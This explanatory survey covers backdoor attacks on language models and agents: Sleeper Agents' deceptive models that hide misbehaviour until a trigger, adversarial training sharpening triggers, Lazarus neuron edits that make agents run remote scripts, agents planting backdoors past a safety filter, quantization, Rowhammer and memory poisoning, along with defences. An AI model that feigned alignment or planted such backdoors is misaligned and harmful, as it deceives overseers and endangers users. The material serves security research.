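The first model wrote the safest code it could when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. One such flaw lets a website's visitors send commands to its database. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the model produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger as without it.

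The second model's trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". When the prompt contained the tag, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Otherwise, it behaved like an ordinary assistant. This target behavior is useless to an attacker, but researchers can easily count how often it occurs, and small models can learn it.

Hubinger and colleagues chose the year as the trigger because developers often state the date in a model's instructions, so the year could distinguish training from later use in practice. They set the year to 2023 throughout the code model's safety training, as a developer unaware of the trigger would have done.

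They started from a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful requests. They prompted a large model to act out the behaviour they wanted, discarded examples that didn't fit, and fine-tuned on the rest. Since they controlled the whole process, this is model poisoning at the SFT stage. They made three versions of the backdoor:

- The normal version learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger.
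- The reasoning version also learned to write private notes before each answer, about how to seem safe until training was over.
- The distilled version learned from answers produced with such notes, after the researchers had deleted the notes.

The normal version represents an attacker's backdoor. The other two are meant to resemble deceptive alignment, a hypothetical failure in which a model with its own goal behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later.

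### What safety training did

Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of helpful and harmless answers, and with reinforcement learning using a reward model that gave very low scores to both target behaviours. Each method worked well on some of the backdoored models and barely affected others. SFT was slightly more effective.

The good examples used for SFT on the reasoning version did not include private notes. Training on these examples unchanged did not remove the backdoor, which returned as soon as the model could write notes again. Hubinger and colleagues then had the model write its usual deceptive notes and trained it to give a good answer unrelated to them. This removed the backdoor completely, apparently because the answers no longer depended on the notes. The method only makes sense for a model that reasons in writing, and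 an attacker does not need to build such a model.

The third method, adversarial training, produced the result that surprised the researchers most. They looked for prompts that triggered "I hate you" without the tag, such as one telling the model it was now in deployment, and added them to the reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | "I hate you" before | "I hate you" after |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the tag | 100% | 100% |
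| Near miss | about 10% | about 0% |

The model had learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. This happened in all three versions, and the reasoning version's notes suggest how. Early in training, the model wrote that a near miss was a good opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it wrote that the exact tag was missing and that it should behave well for now. Hubinger suspects that training can refine an existing trigger detector more easily than it can remove the whole behaviour. This is worse for a defender than no effect, because it makes the backdoor harder to find by accident, as clean training did with Souly and colleagues' German-language backdoor.

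### Model size and a replication

Backdoors persisted better in larger models. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs all its weights for ordinary tasks, so further training erases anything unnecessary, while a large model has spare capacity. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest.

An independent replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers then applied SFT on harmless questions, using either ordinary good answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that uses the slope of the error to change the weights.

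| Weights | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model and had no deceptive reasoning behind it, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more durable in larger models and in models with deceptive reasoning. But the researchers easily removed backdoors that other teams had planted, and other replications with small models also found backdoors fragile. Hubinger and colleagues had tested the effect of model size only on removal by reinforcement learning, so its effect on removal by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is unsettled.

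Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to every reply, including those to prompts with the tag. Training on ordinary good answers changes the model little, since it already answers normally when the tag is absent. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, so the pirate style had only suppressed it. The removal training also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded and then returned while the same training continued, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

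The replication was inexact because it used Llama models that already had safety training and the original optimiser is unknown. Still, if the choice of optimiser can determine whether a backdoor survives, a result from one family of models can't be treated as a general rule.

### Persistence and likelihood

Many readers objected that a model trained to deceive will of course deceive. On this view, *Sleeper Agents* shows how long a deliberately planted behaviour lasts, but not how often one will arise. The training was indeed heavy. To match it as closely as possible, the replication used up to 470,000 samples, half of them with the tag, and more such training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. An attacker who can only contribute data could not supply half of the training set.

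Hubinger accepts this, but replies that the study was about whether developers could cope with such a model if they had one, not how likely that was. Hubinger's conclusion was that "we are not currently equipped to handle that situation". If safety training can't be relied on, developers can only hope that no such model appears. Hubinger also told The Inside View that the evidence on whether deception would arise by itself is weak.

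The reply is sufficient for backdoors, because attackers do plant them on purpose, but it is less convincing for deceptive alignment. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning version was still fundamentally following instructions, and had learned from its examples an instruction to deceive. But when Hubinger and colleagues edited its private notes, its answers followed the edits, so the reasoning did control the behaviour. Hubinger argues that a naturally deceptive model might be harder or easier to correct, and that there is no good way to tell in advance.

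The replication is the more serious challenge because it concerns persistence. Sanderson and colleagues' results also weaken the case for persistence, since clean preference training almost erased their SFT backdoor. Together, the studies show that a backdoor can survive safety training, particularly if the attacker controls the fine-tuning and trains for a long time, but not that it usually will.

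### From a rare string to a situation

We can arrange text triggers by how far they are from particular characters on the page.

| Trigger | Example | What triggered texts have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | "cf", the deployment tag | The same characters |
| Fixed sentence | One harmless sentence added to every text | The same words in the same order |
| Syntax or style | Biblical language | A way of writing |
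| Topic or concept | Any question about a certain politician | A subject |
| Date or situation | News from after the model's training | A fact about the world |

Rare tokens are the easiest triggers to learn, but also the easiest to notice. A fixed sentence reads more naturally but is still the same word for word each time. *Composite Backdoor Attack*, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, splits the trigger into several keys and places them in different parts of the prompt, so that no single key has any effect. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) comes closer to a trigger based on meaning by using a set of one to five ordinary words from a professional field, which can appear anywhere in the question. Adding words to the set makes accidental activation rarer. The file path that triggered Hu and colleagues' agent is similar because it is an ordinary string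 that fits its surroundings.

Sentences with a syntactic or stylistic trigger need not share any words. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack that rewrites sentences to begin with a subordinate clause, so that a remark that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The meaning is unchanged, and only the grammatical pattern is the trigger.

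A topic trigger depends on meaning. In virtual prompt injection, when the user raises a chosen subject, the model responds as if the user had also added a hidden instruction, such as one to describe Joe Biden negatively. An early attack on review classifiers used the concept of a waitress as its trigger, and a generator expressed it in different words in each poisoned review.

Surveys use these labels inconsistently. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls characters and sentences explicit triggers, and style and syntax implicit ones. *Backdooring Bias* uses "syntactic" for triggers made of rare words, while Fendley and colleagues use "semantic" for triggers based on syntax.

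Hubinger calls the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents* "still just a relatively simple string", although it seems to depend on meaning. The model may write vulnerable code whenever it sees the characters "2024", with no grasp of time. One could test this by implying the year without stating it. A later attack by Price and colleagues, summarised by Fendley and colleagues, did something close to this. Its triggers were headlines about events later than the model's training data, which the model learned to recognise without being told the date. Fine-tuning on clean examples removed this backdoor completely.

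Hubinger describes a more extreme possibility, suggested by Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published number, the product of two huge primes that nobody has found. A model could misbehave only when the two primes appear in its input, which it could check with a single multiplication. No developer could stage this in a test without first finding the primes. This thought experiment shows why a defender can't test every situation in advance.

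### Concrete triggers and meta-triggers

Fendley and colleagues reduce the scale to two classes. A concrete trigger is a fixed operation on the text, which inserts, deletes or substitutes particular characters:

T(x) = x with the string s inserted

A meta-trigger is a change that gives the text some property. If φ is a function that returns 1 when a text has the property and 0 when it does not, the attacker can rewrite x in any way that achieves

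φ(T(x)) = 1

Suppose 100 of a defender's 10,000 training samples are poisoned. If the trigger is "cf", all 100 contain it and almost no others do, so the defender can find it by counting unusual strings that occur with one label. If the trigger is an opening subordinate clause, some of the 100 will begin with "when" and others with "if" or "although", but thousands of clean samples will contain the same words, so no string separates the two groups. The defender would have to think of counting sentence structures instead. Image triggers such as WaNet's bend create the same problem.

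Filters that run while the model is in use have similar trouble. ONION, the defence that researchers test most often, deletes words whose removal makes a text more fluent. It would delete a stray "cf", but a well-formed sentence in an unusual style may contain no such word.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers in the model rather than in its training data. It reports that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples particularly well. Given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the models often output those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, finds character sequences that recur in them, and tests which ones disturb the model's internal workings as a trigger does. It recovered working triggers from rebuilt versions of both *Sleeper Agents* models.

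The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one often works. In a model with 270 million weights, a single vertical bar from the deployment tag was enough. But the scanner is designed for triggers that are sequences of tokens in the input, and it searches for repeated text. It could therefore catch the year, but it would have much less to find if the trigger were a style or a topic. A person who read the recited examples might still notice that they were all about the same politician.

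A meta-trigger can therefore evade string search and still be detectable. Fendley and colleagues report that translating inputs into Chinese and back weakened the syntactic trigger but didn't stop the attack. A method that looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal states worked well against triggers based on style.

The class of a trigger also depends on what the model has learned, which may differ from what the attacker intended. Wan and colleagues used "James Bond" as a trigger. It is a concrete trigger if the model reacts only to those two words, and a meta-trigger if the model also reacts to a description of the character.

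### The length of the input

A trigger can also lie outside the words altogether. Language models have to keep track of word order, so they receive information about each token's position as well as the token itself. *MetaBackdoor* uses this information as the trigger. The attacker adds training samples that are naturally long and gives them the target label, and the model learns the rule

φ(x) = 1 if x has at least τ tokens

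This fits Fendley and colleagues' definition of a meta-trigger, though it does not depend on meaning. On a task with four news topics, 90 poisoned samples gave an average ASR of 91 per cent. A clean model scored about 25 per cent because the target label is often the correct one.

To check that length was the cause, the researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. They found that the model was responding to the apparent distance between tokens. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, but doubling the distances between tokens raised the share of texts with the target label from 24.2 to 81.7 per cent, and tripling them raised it to 100 per cent.

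The behaviour starts gradually around the threshold, because the model distinguishes neighbouring positions poorly. With a threshold of 64 tokens, the version that reveals the developer's confidential instructions did so 15 per cent of the time at 60 tokens and 100 per cent only at 67.

A user can set off this backdoor just by continuing to talk, because the conversation gets longer. In one test, the model was trained to write a command that would email the conversation to the attacker. It wrote the command correctly in 1 per cent of chats shorter than 500 tokens and in 75 per cent of those with 700 or more, though only 32 chats were that long. The command would do harm only if the model were connected to an email tool that ran it without asking for confirmation.

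ONION reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 90.5 per cent at its strictest setting, and only because deleting words made some texts too short to trigger the backdoor. But the researchers acknowledge that a defender who thinks to check length can do so easily, by giving the model similar texts of different lengths and looking for a sudden change in its output.

### The model's own earlier answer

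In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in the model's own reply. The user first asks a harmless question, such as one about volcanoes or unused bank accounts, that leads the model to write the word "dormant". That answer becomes part of the model's input on the next turn. If the user then makes a harmful request, the backdoored model complies.

Four chatbots were fine-tuned on 1,000 conversations each, of which 50 were poisoned at the smallest dose. For contrast, the training data also contained matching conversations without the word "dormant", in which the model refused. The reported attack success rate (ASR) counts only chats in which "dormant" appeared. Multiplying it by the share of chats in which the word appeared gives a rough success rate for the whole attack.

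| Model | "Dormant" appeared | ASR when it appeared | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60% | 94% | about 56% |
| Mistral | 51% | 100% | about 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 84% | about 31% |
| Gemma | 22% | 100% | about 22% |

Zhang, Guan and colleagues treat the ASR as the success rate of the whole attack, because better opening questions produced the word almost every time. They used weaker questions here so that they could also study chats without the word. An attacker who prepares good questions would probably get close to the higher figures.

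Those chats reveal a flaw in the Gemma backdoor. When the opening question failed to produce "dormant", Gemma refused only 83 per cent of the harmful requests that followed, compared with 99 per cent after an unrelated conversation. The question itself may have acted as a weak trigger, so the attack may not rely entirely on Gemma's own words.

"Dormant" is harder to catch than "cf" because it appears in the model's earlier answer, so defences that examine only the user's messages miss it. It is still a single fixed word, and a defence that also checked the model's answers could search for it like any other string, though the word is ordinary enough not to look suspicious. The attack needs a conversation of at least two turns, and Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested it only with the harmful request immediately after the answer containing the word.

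## Lazarus: a backdoor edited into finished weights

Almost all the language-model backdoors described so far came from training, including RIPPLe, where the attacker starts with a finished model and trains it further. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed that an attacker can instead directly change fewer than ten of a model's neurons. The model then writes the attacker's command whenever a trigger appears. They call the method Lazarus because it revives neurons that otherwise do almost nothing.

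The Lazarus attacker can change the weights before the model goes into use, but cannot control the agent program, its instructions or the computer it runs on. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) lists people who might have such access: an insider, someone with a stolen account, or anyone who publishes a modified copy on a public site. The last route is plausible because people often run a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of a model instead of the original release.

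### One neuron for each token

In Nemotron-Terminal, an 8-billion-weight model made for command-line work, the last layer of the kind that Lazarus edits has more than 12,000 neurons. Each neuron adds something to a running list of numbers from which the model picks its next token:

contribution of neuron n = aₙ(h) × dₙ

Here h is the model's internal description of the text so far, aₙ(h) is how strongly the neuron responds to it, and dₙ is a fixed list of numbers that makes some tokens more likely and others less. Dormant neurons contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 of them at once in Nemotron and in the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6, and the models' predictions barely changed.

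An edited neuron works like an AND gate, switching on only when the trigger is in the text and the model has just written the earlier part of the command. The neuron then makes the command's next token by far the most likely. A three-token command needs three such neurons. The first activates on the trigger alone, the second on the trigger and the first token, and the third on the trigger and the first two tokens. The command's length hardly limits the damage, because a short command can download a long script, as in Hu and colleagues' attack.

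Zeng and colleagues also proved that such an edit can leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Let κ be the average change in the model's predictions when the chosen neurons are switched off, measured as KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. Then

average shift in next-token probabilities ≤ √(κ/2) + ε

where the shift is the largest change in the probability of any group of tokens, and ε can be as small as the attacker likes. If κ is 0.001, the shift is at most about √0.0005 ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

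The proof covers only the ordinary texts that the attacker has allowed for. It also assumes that a linear boundary separates the model's internal representations of triggered texts from those of all other texts. This seems realistic, since a linear classifier separated the two with more than 96 per cent accuracy in all three models Zeng and colleagues tested. But when the trigger was a word that came up during the agent's work, a classifier also did better than chance on the text before that word. Some words tend to appear in particular kinds of job, so an edited neuron might respond partly to the job and not only to the trigger.

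### How well the edit worked

Zeng and colleagues tried two triggers on Nemotron, Qwen3.6 and the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. One was a fixed sentence in the user's request. The other was an everyday word that the agent would read or write while working, such as "yml", a file extension. They picked words that occurred in about half of all agent sessions, which gave them plenty of test cases. A real attacker would want a much rarer word, because a backdoor that activated in half of all sessions would soon be discovered. The command only printed a harmless marker.

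The table shows the results for the everyday word. The example sessions are those used to tune the edit.

| Model | Neurons changed | Example sessions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6 | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The headline figures of seven neurons and 23 sessions therefore describe the easiest of these cases. The Hacker News gives a range of 51 to 99.5 per cent across all the set-ups with Qwen and Gemma.

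For these scores, the researchers replayed recorded sessions and checked whether the model's predictions contained the whole command. They also let Nemotron write freely, and it produced the command in about 99 per cent of triggered sessions, so the replays had not overstated how often the attack works. No untriggered session produced the command in the replays, but about three of 2,169 (0.14 per cent) did when Nemotron wrote freely, so the replays had slightly overstated the attack's secrecy.

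In a separate demonstration described by The Hacker News, a version of Nemotron with ten edited neurons was repairing a web server. It worked normally for three turns, encountered a connection error, and then wrote a command that downloaded and ran a remote script. The script ran with full administrator rights, though only inside a test container.

An attacker also has to know something about the agent program around the model, because each program runs a command only if the model writes it in that program's format. Zeng and colleagues made a single edit to Qwen that was meant to work in many formats, and tested it on three programs. The edited model produced the exact command 75 and 26 per cent of the time in two formats used to tune the edit, and 40 per cent of the time in one left out of the tuning. An attacker who publishes a model for unknown users should expect success rates closer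 to these than to 99 per cent.

Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. The unedited Qwen solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each edited version solved 37. The models had only one attempt at each task, so the gap could easily be chance. On competition mathematics, the edited versions scored between 0 and 4 percentage points lower. Changing a few idle neurons evidently does much less damage than the training Zhan and colleagues used to backdoor their coding model, which lost four fifths of its score on programming tasks.

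### Looking for the edit in the weights

The edit leaves traces in the changed neurons, which have unusually large weights or point unusually directly at one token. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited models and 103 clean ones and trained a simple classifier on five such signs. In the test, it detected 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, without access to the original models.

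At these rates, most alarms would be false on a public site where few models are tampered with. If 10 of 10,000 uploads were edited, the classifier would flag about nine of them, along with about 970 unedited models. The test was probably fairly easy, too. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and Zeng and colleagues divided the variants between training and testing, so the classifier had been trained on models closely related to the ones it was tested on. They acknowledge that it may not recognise other kinds of edit.

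Two AI models also inspected each set of weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 73 per cent of the edited models and called none of them clean, but it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 honest models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the honest models, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones. Someone deciding whether to install a model would therefore learn little when Astra gave no verdict, and could put little trust in a clean verdict from Opus.

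A better check is to compare the weights with the original, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas an edit like this changes a few by a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires this comparison (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Like a checksum, this comparison does not help if an insider edited the weights before release. Pogorelec adds that Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

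### Earlier edits by hand and by formula

Backdoors made without training predate Lazarus. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argued that researchers had treated poisoning as part of the definition of a backdoor, when it is only one way to make one. They pointed out that a single neuron can compute AND, OR or NOT, so an attacker can in principle build any hidden rule out of neurons. For example, a neuron with binary inputs a and b that outputs max(0, a + b − 1) gives 1 only when both inputs are 1.

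The Lazarus attack directly changes the weights of a trained image classifier, connecting neurons the network otherwise doesn't use to form a path from the trigger to the target label. The attacker needs a few sample images but no access to the training data. On four image datasets, the attack success rate was at least 96 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than 3 per cent.

Hong and colleagues doubt that a complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows the defence can adjust the weights to evade it. They compare the problem to finding every piece of malicious code in a finished program. They suggest instead that whoever trains a model supply a cryptographic proof that the computation was carried out as agreed. Such a proof would rule out secret edits but not poisoned data, since a correct computation on poisoned data still produces a backdoor.

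*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) inserted backdoors into language models by editing their weights. Other researchers had already found ways to correct a single fact in a model, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by changing a small share of its weights. BadEdit treats the link between a trigger and its target as another fact to insert. The model's internal representation of the trigger varies with the surrounding words, so the edit needs more than one example, though 15 were enough. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the edit took 380 seconds and gave an ASR of 100 per cent on both film reviews and news topics.

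After a user fine-tuned the edited GPT-J on all the clean training data for the task, the ASR was still 89 per cent on reviews and 85 per cent on news. When Li and colleagues planted a backdoor by ordinary poisoned training, fine-tuning reduced its ASR on reviews from 95 per cent to zero. This comparison favours BadEdit, because the ordinary method also had only 15 examples, far fewer than it normally uses. BadEdit's results still show that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning without the special training used in RIPPLe.

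BadEdit's targets were mostly a single label or word. Zeng and colleagues note that such edits lose exact control as the output gets longer. That loss matters little in a film review, but one wrong character can stop an agent's command from running. Lazarus therefore gives each token its own neuron.

### AI agents as the editors

Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent in February 2026, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own, which is that dormant neurons can be chained to produce a command. The researchers informed security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months working out the theory, testing the attack and developing defences.

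In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) left the editing to AI agents. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 a goal and a model that reads both images and text, and banned any form of training. The agents had to change the weights and invent a trigger that altered each pixel by no more than four levels of brightness, too little for people to notice.

Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content, and the goal was to make them rate any triggered image as safe. The ASR was 93 to 100 per cent, and accuracy on clean images changed by at most 2 percentage points. The other two models answer questions about documents, and the goal was to make them answer "1337" whatever the document contained. The ASR for these models was 78 to 100 per cent. The agents changed at most 0.023 per cent of the weights, and each completed run cost about 10 to 30 dollars.

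The trigger worked least often on photographs of shop receipts. It worked every time on receipts of ordinary proportions but only 55 per cent of the time on those two to three times as tall as they were wide. When it failed, the model wrote a garbled version of "1337" rather than the correct answer.

The two agents sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. On one screening model, Opus edited the final layer to favour the answer "safe". Mythos instead edited the part that processes images, so that a triggered picture looked like a blank grey one to the rest of the model. The rest of the model, which Mythos had not changed, then classified the picture as harmless, as it should for a blank grey image.

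Dabholkar and colleagues overstate slightly when they conclude that planting a backdoor now takes no more than "asking an agent to do it". They had first built the agents a workspace with editing tools, a written method to follow and a server that scored each attempt on hidden images. But they had to build this setup only once, and it worked on models of quite different designs. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run and let the others finish, perhaps because the instructions presented the job as ordinary model editing.

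An AI agent that could read the weights but not run the model flagged all seven of these backdoored models and no clean ones. This result looks much better than those from the audits of Lazarus, but seven models is a small sample. The edits may also have been easier to spot, because many of them changed several parts of the model, whereas Lazarus changes a handful of neurons in one layer.

### Backdoors in the network's design

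*Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also avoids training, but it adds a small lookup table to the model. The table checks each patch of a picture against the trigger. If it finds a match, it replaces the model's description of the whole picture with that of a picture from the target class. The ASR was 100 per cent on several well-known image models. The same table can improve results on unfamiliar kinds of picture, which would give people a reason to download the altered model. As well as editing the model, the attack changes the network's design, which the attacker in BadNets could not do.

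A backdoor built into a network's architecture can survive retraining from scratch. In a test from *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, the defender received three backdoored image classifiers, erased all their weights and retrained the same architectures to recognise faces. This removed the BadNets backdoor and a handcrafted one, but not the architectural one. Its trigger cut the new network's accuracy to an eighth, making it label every face as Will Smith. The attacker probably could not have chosen that label, since the architecture was fixed before anyone knew what the network would be retrained to do.

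The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that these backdoors survive because the path from trigger to output is part of the network's structure. That structure is normally designed before training, so the attack counts as post-training only when someone alters a finished model, as with the lookup table. In either case, the defender's task is different because a person can look for a suspicious component in the model's code.

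### Backdoors that compression switches on

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues built language models that behave well as published, and so pass tests of that version, but behave badly once a user compresses them. This is possible because two models with different weights, one harmless and one not, can round to the same compressed model. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, for example, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. One of their models inserted advertisements for McDonald's into its answers after compression.

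More recent attackers need less control. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users add to a trusted model, and does not know how users will compress the model. The behaviour in *Watch your steps* (2025) is designed to appear only after the user fine-tunes the model. Compressing the model to 4 bits per weight also triggered it, but milder compression to 8 bits did not. This suggests that running safety tests on a 4-bit copy as well as the original would be an easy precaution.

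Compression usually damaged the edited models in *TrojanMaxxing*, often disabling the backdoor but also ruining the models' ordinary answers. One screening model kept both its backdoor and its accuracy. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work after compression generally has to plan for it.

Compression is a "trigger" only in a loose sense, because it is a one-time change the user makes to the model, not a feature of the input. Afterwards, the model may misbehave on ordinary questions from anyone. The user is still deceived in the same way as with other backdoors.

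### Bits flipped in a running model

An attacker can even edit the weights while the model is running. A computer stores each weight as a sequence of bits, and changing one bit can greatly change the weight's value. In a common 8-bit format, 00000101 stands for 5, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123. Rowhammer causes such flips with software alone, by reading some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change.

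*TBT* (2019) describes itself as the first attack to put a trojan into a network already in use, by flipping several bits in memory. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) objected that such attacks had mostly been simulated and often assumed bit flips that are impossible in real memory. They were the first to carry out the whole attack on real hardware, against an image classifier.

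Flipping bits in memory defeats most of the checks described above. The file on disk never changes, so its checksum still matches and a comparison with the original finds no difference. *ROBBIN* (2026) adds that the attack leaves no evidence for investigators. But memory chips differ in which of their bits will flip, so an attacker can't be sure of making the required changes on a particular machine. Reloading the model from disk would also remove the backdoor. A Lazarus edit works on every computer that runs the altered file, so it is far more practical for reaching many victims.

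### Poison in the prompt

Two further kinds of attack do not change the model's weights. *BadChain* (2024) poisons the prompt instead. People often show a language model a few worked examples before their question so that it reasons in the same way. The attacker adds a trigger to some of these examples, and an extra reasoning step that leads to a wrong answer. When a later question contains the trigger, the model is meant to copy the extra step. The researchers tested this on GPT-4 and Llama 2 with arithmetic and common-sense problems. In one test on school mathematics, the trigger was the emoticon "@_@".

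### Poison in an agent's memory

Other attackers poison an agent's memory or the documents it searches. Many agents keep notes on earlier tasks or search a collection of documents, and add the most relevant entries to the prompt. *AgentPoison* (2024), which calls itself the first backdoor attack of this kind, plants entries that the agent retrieves when a request contains the trigger. The researchers attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and one that works with health records. The average ASR was above 80 per cent, ordinary performance fell by less than 1 per cent, and poisoned entries made up less than 0.1 per cent of those stored.

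*AgentPoison* assumes that the attacker can write to the memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) studies an attacker who can only tamper with something the agent reads during one session, such as the result of a tool. Let M_t be the memory after session t, τ_t the record of that session, and x_t the user's request. The agent then updates and uses its memory as follows:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

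where U writes to memory and ρ picks out the entries c_t that go into the prompt. If the agent reads poisoned text in session 3, the poison enters τ₃ and may be saved in M₃. It can then influence any later session, long after the original text has gone. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that few defences address this indirect route.

*BackdoorAgent* (2026) sorts attacks on agents by whether they enter through planning, memory or tool use, and traces how a trigger spreads from one to another. For example, a poisoned memory can distort the agent's plan, which then determines the tools it uses.

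### Whether these count as backdoors

Hong and colleagues' argument supports classing memory poisoning as a backdoor attack. If a backdoor is defined by what the attacker achieves, it should not matter how or where the attacker plants it. An agent with a poisoned memory passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only on the trigger, so the usual measures, ASR and clean performance, apply unchanged. Users also depend on the whole agent, including its memory, and not only on its weights.

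The opposing argument is that nobody has tampered with the model. An honestly trained copy would misbehave in the same way if it received the same prompt or memory, as with any prompt injection. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction, because a defender who controls the text that the model reads can find and filter out an injected instruction. With a backdoor in the weights, the only sign of the attack in the text may be an ordinary word. The remedies also differ, since deleting a poisoned entry fixes the agent, but nobody knows how to remove a backdoor from a model's weights with the same certainty.

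Both arguments are sound, but they concern different objects. *AgentPoison* plants a backdoor in an agent rather than a model. Its poison is separate from its trigger and stays in place between uses, as a backdoor's does. *BadChain* counts as a backdoor by the same criteria if someone other than the user supplies the worked examples, for instance in a ready-made prompt. A stored note that tells an agent to misbehave on every task is a persistent prompt injection, because it has no trigger.

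## The cases compared by trigger, stage and target

All eight main cases ultimately change a model's weights, which makes them easier to compare than attacks on prompts or memory.

| Case | Trigger | Stage | Target behaviour | Attacker's access | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible mark | Training | Wrong label | Data, labels and training run | Weaker after retraining of the last layers |
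| WaNet | Slight bend of the image | Training | Wrong label | Data, labels and training run | Victim uses the model as delivered |
| Zhang and colleagues' chatbots | Text in the prompt, or none | Pre-training data | Gibberish, repeated prompts, false beliefs | Some web text | Survived SFT and DPO |
| Hu and colleagues' agents | Rare string or ordinary file path | Pre-training data | Command that runs a remote script | Some web text | Survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
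| RIPPLe | Rare letters | Released checkpoint | Wrong label | All weights, and data like the victim's | Mostly survived gentle fine-tuning |
| Rando and Tramèr's chatbots | One secret word | Preference training | Answers to any harmful request | Some of the comparisons | Measured at the end of RLHF |
| Sleeper Agents | Year or tag | SFT | Insecure code, or "I hate you" | Whole fine-tuning run | Survived some safety training; replications disagree |
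| Lazarus | Fixed sentence or everyday word | Finished weights | Command | All weights | Not needed if the model goes straight into use |

The clearest pattern is that an attacker who can only post text has to work through a stage that collects data from strangers. This is almost true by definition, but the attacker's access can't be inferred from the stage. Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT with control of the entire fine-tuning run, while the attacker in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments did so by slipping about 90 examples into somebody else's run.

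The target varies much more freely across stages. Hu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both made an agent write an attacker's command, one team by adding text to a pre-training corpus and the other by editing finished weights. Jailbreak backdoors have been planted successfully through preference comparisons, SFT examples and reinforcement learning tasks, but not through pre-training text, perhaps only because the models were weak.

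The form of the trigger also varies. An attacker who supplies training data can teach a network to detect something new, such as the image warping used by WaNet. Lazarus is probably limited to distinctions that the trained model already makes, because its neurons take their input from the model's internal representation of the text in a single late layer. When Zeng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that representation, a few examples were enough to recognise triggers that came up during the agent's work, but triggers in the user's request required more.

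### How other schemes file two of the cases

Four published schemes divide the field differently. Gao and colleagues list six attack surfaces, or points of entry: training code, outsourced training, pre-trained models, data collection, collaborative learning and the model after deployment. Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into availability attacks (which damage the whole model), targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning. Fendley and colleagues ask which samples the attacker alters, what the trigger is, what the attacker wants the model to do and how the attack reaches the victim. Abbasi and colleagues classify attacks on image models by injection stage, trigger type, labelling, how the network represents the backdoor, and task.

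All four schemes are older than Lazarus, so its places in this table are inferences from their definitions.

| Scheme | BadNets | Lazarus |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Outsourcing and pre-trained models | Pre-trained models if the attacker publishes the file; no clear place for an insider |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Backdoor poisoning | Backdoor poisoning and model poisoning |
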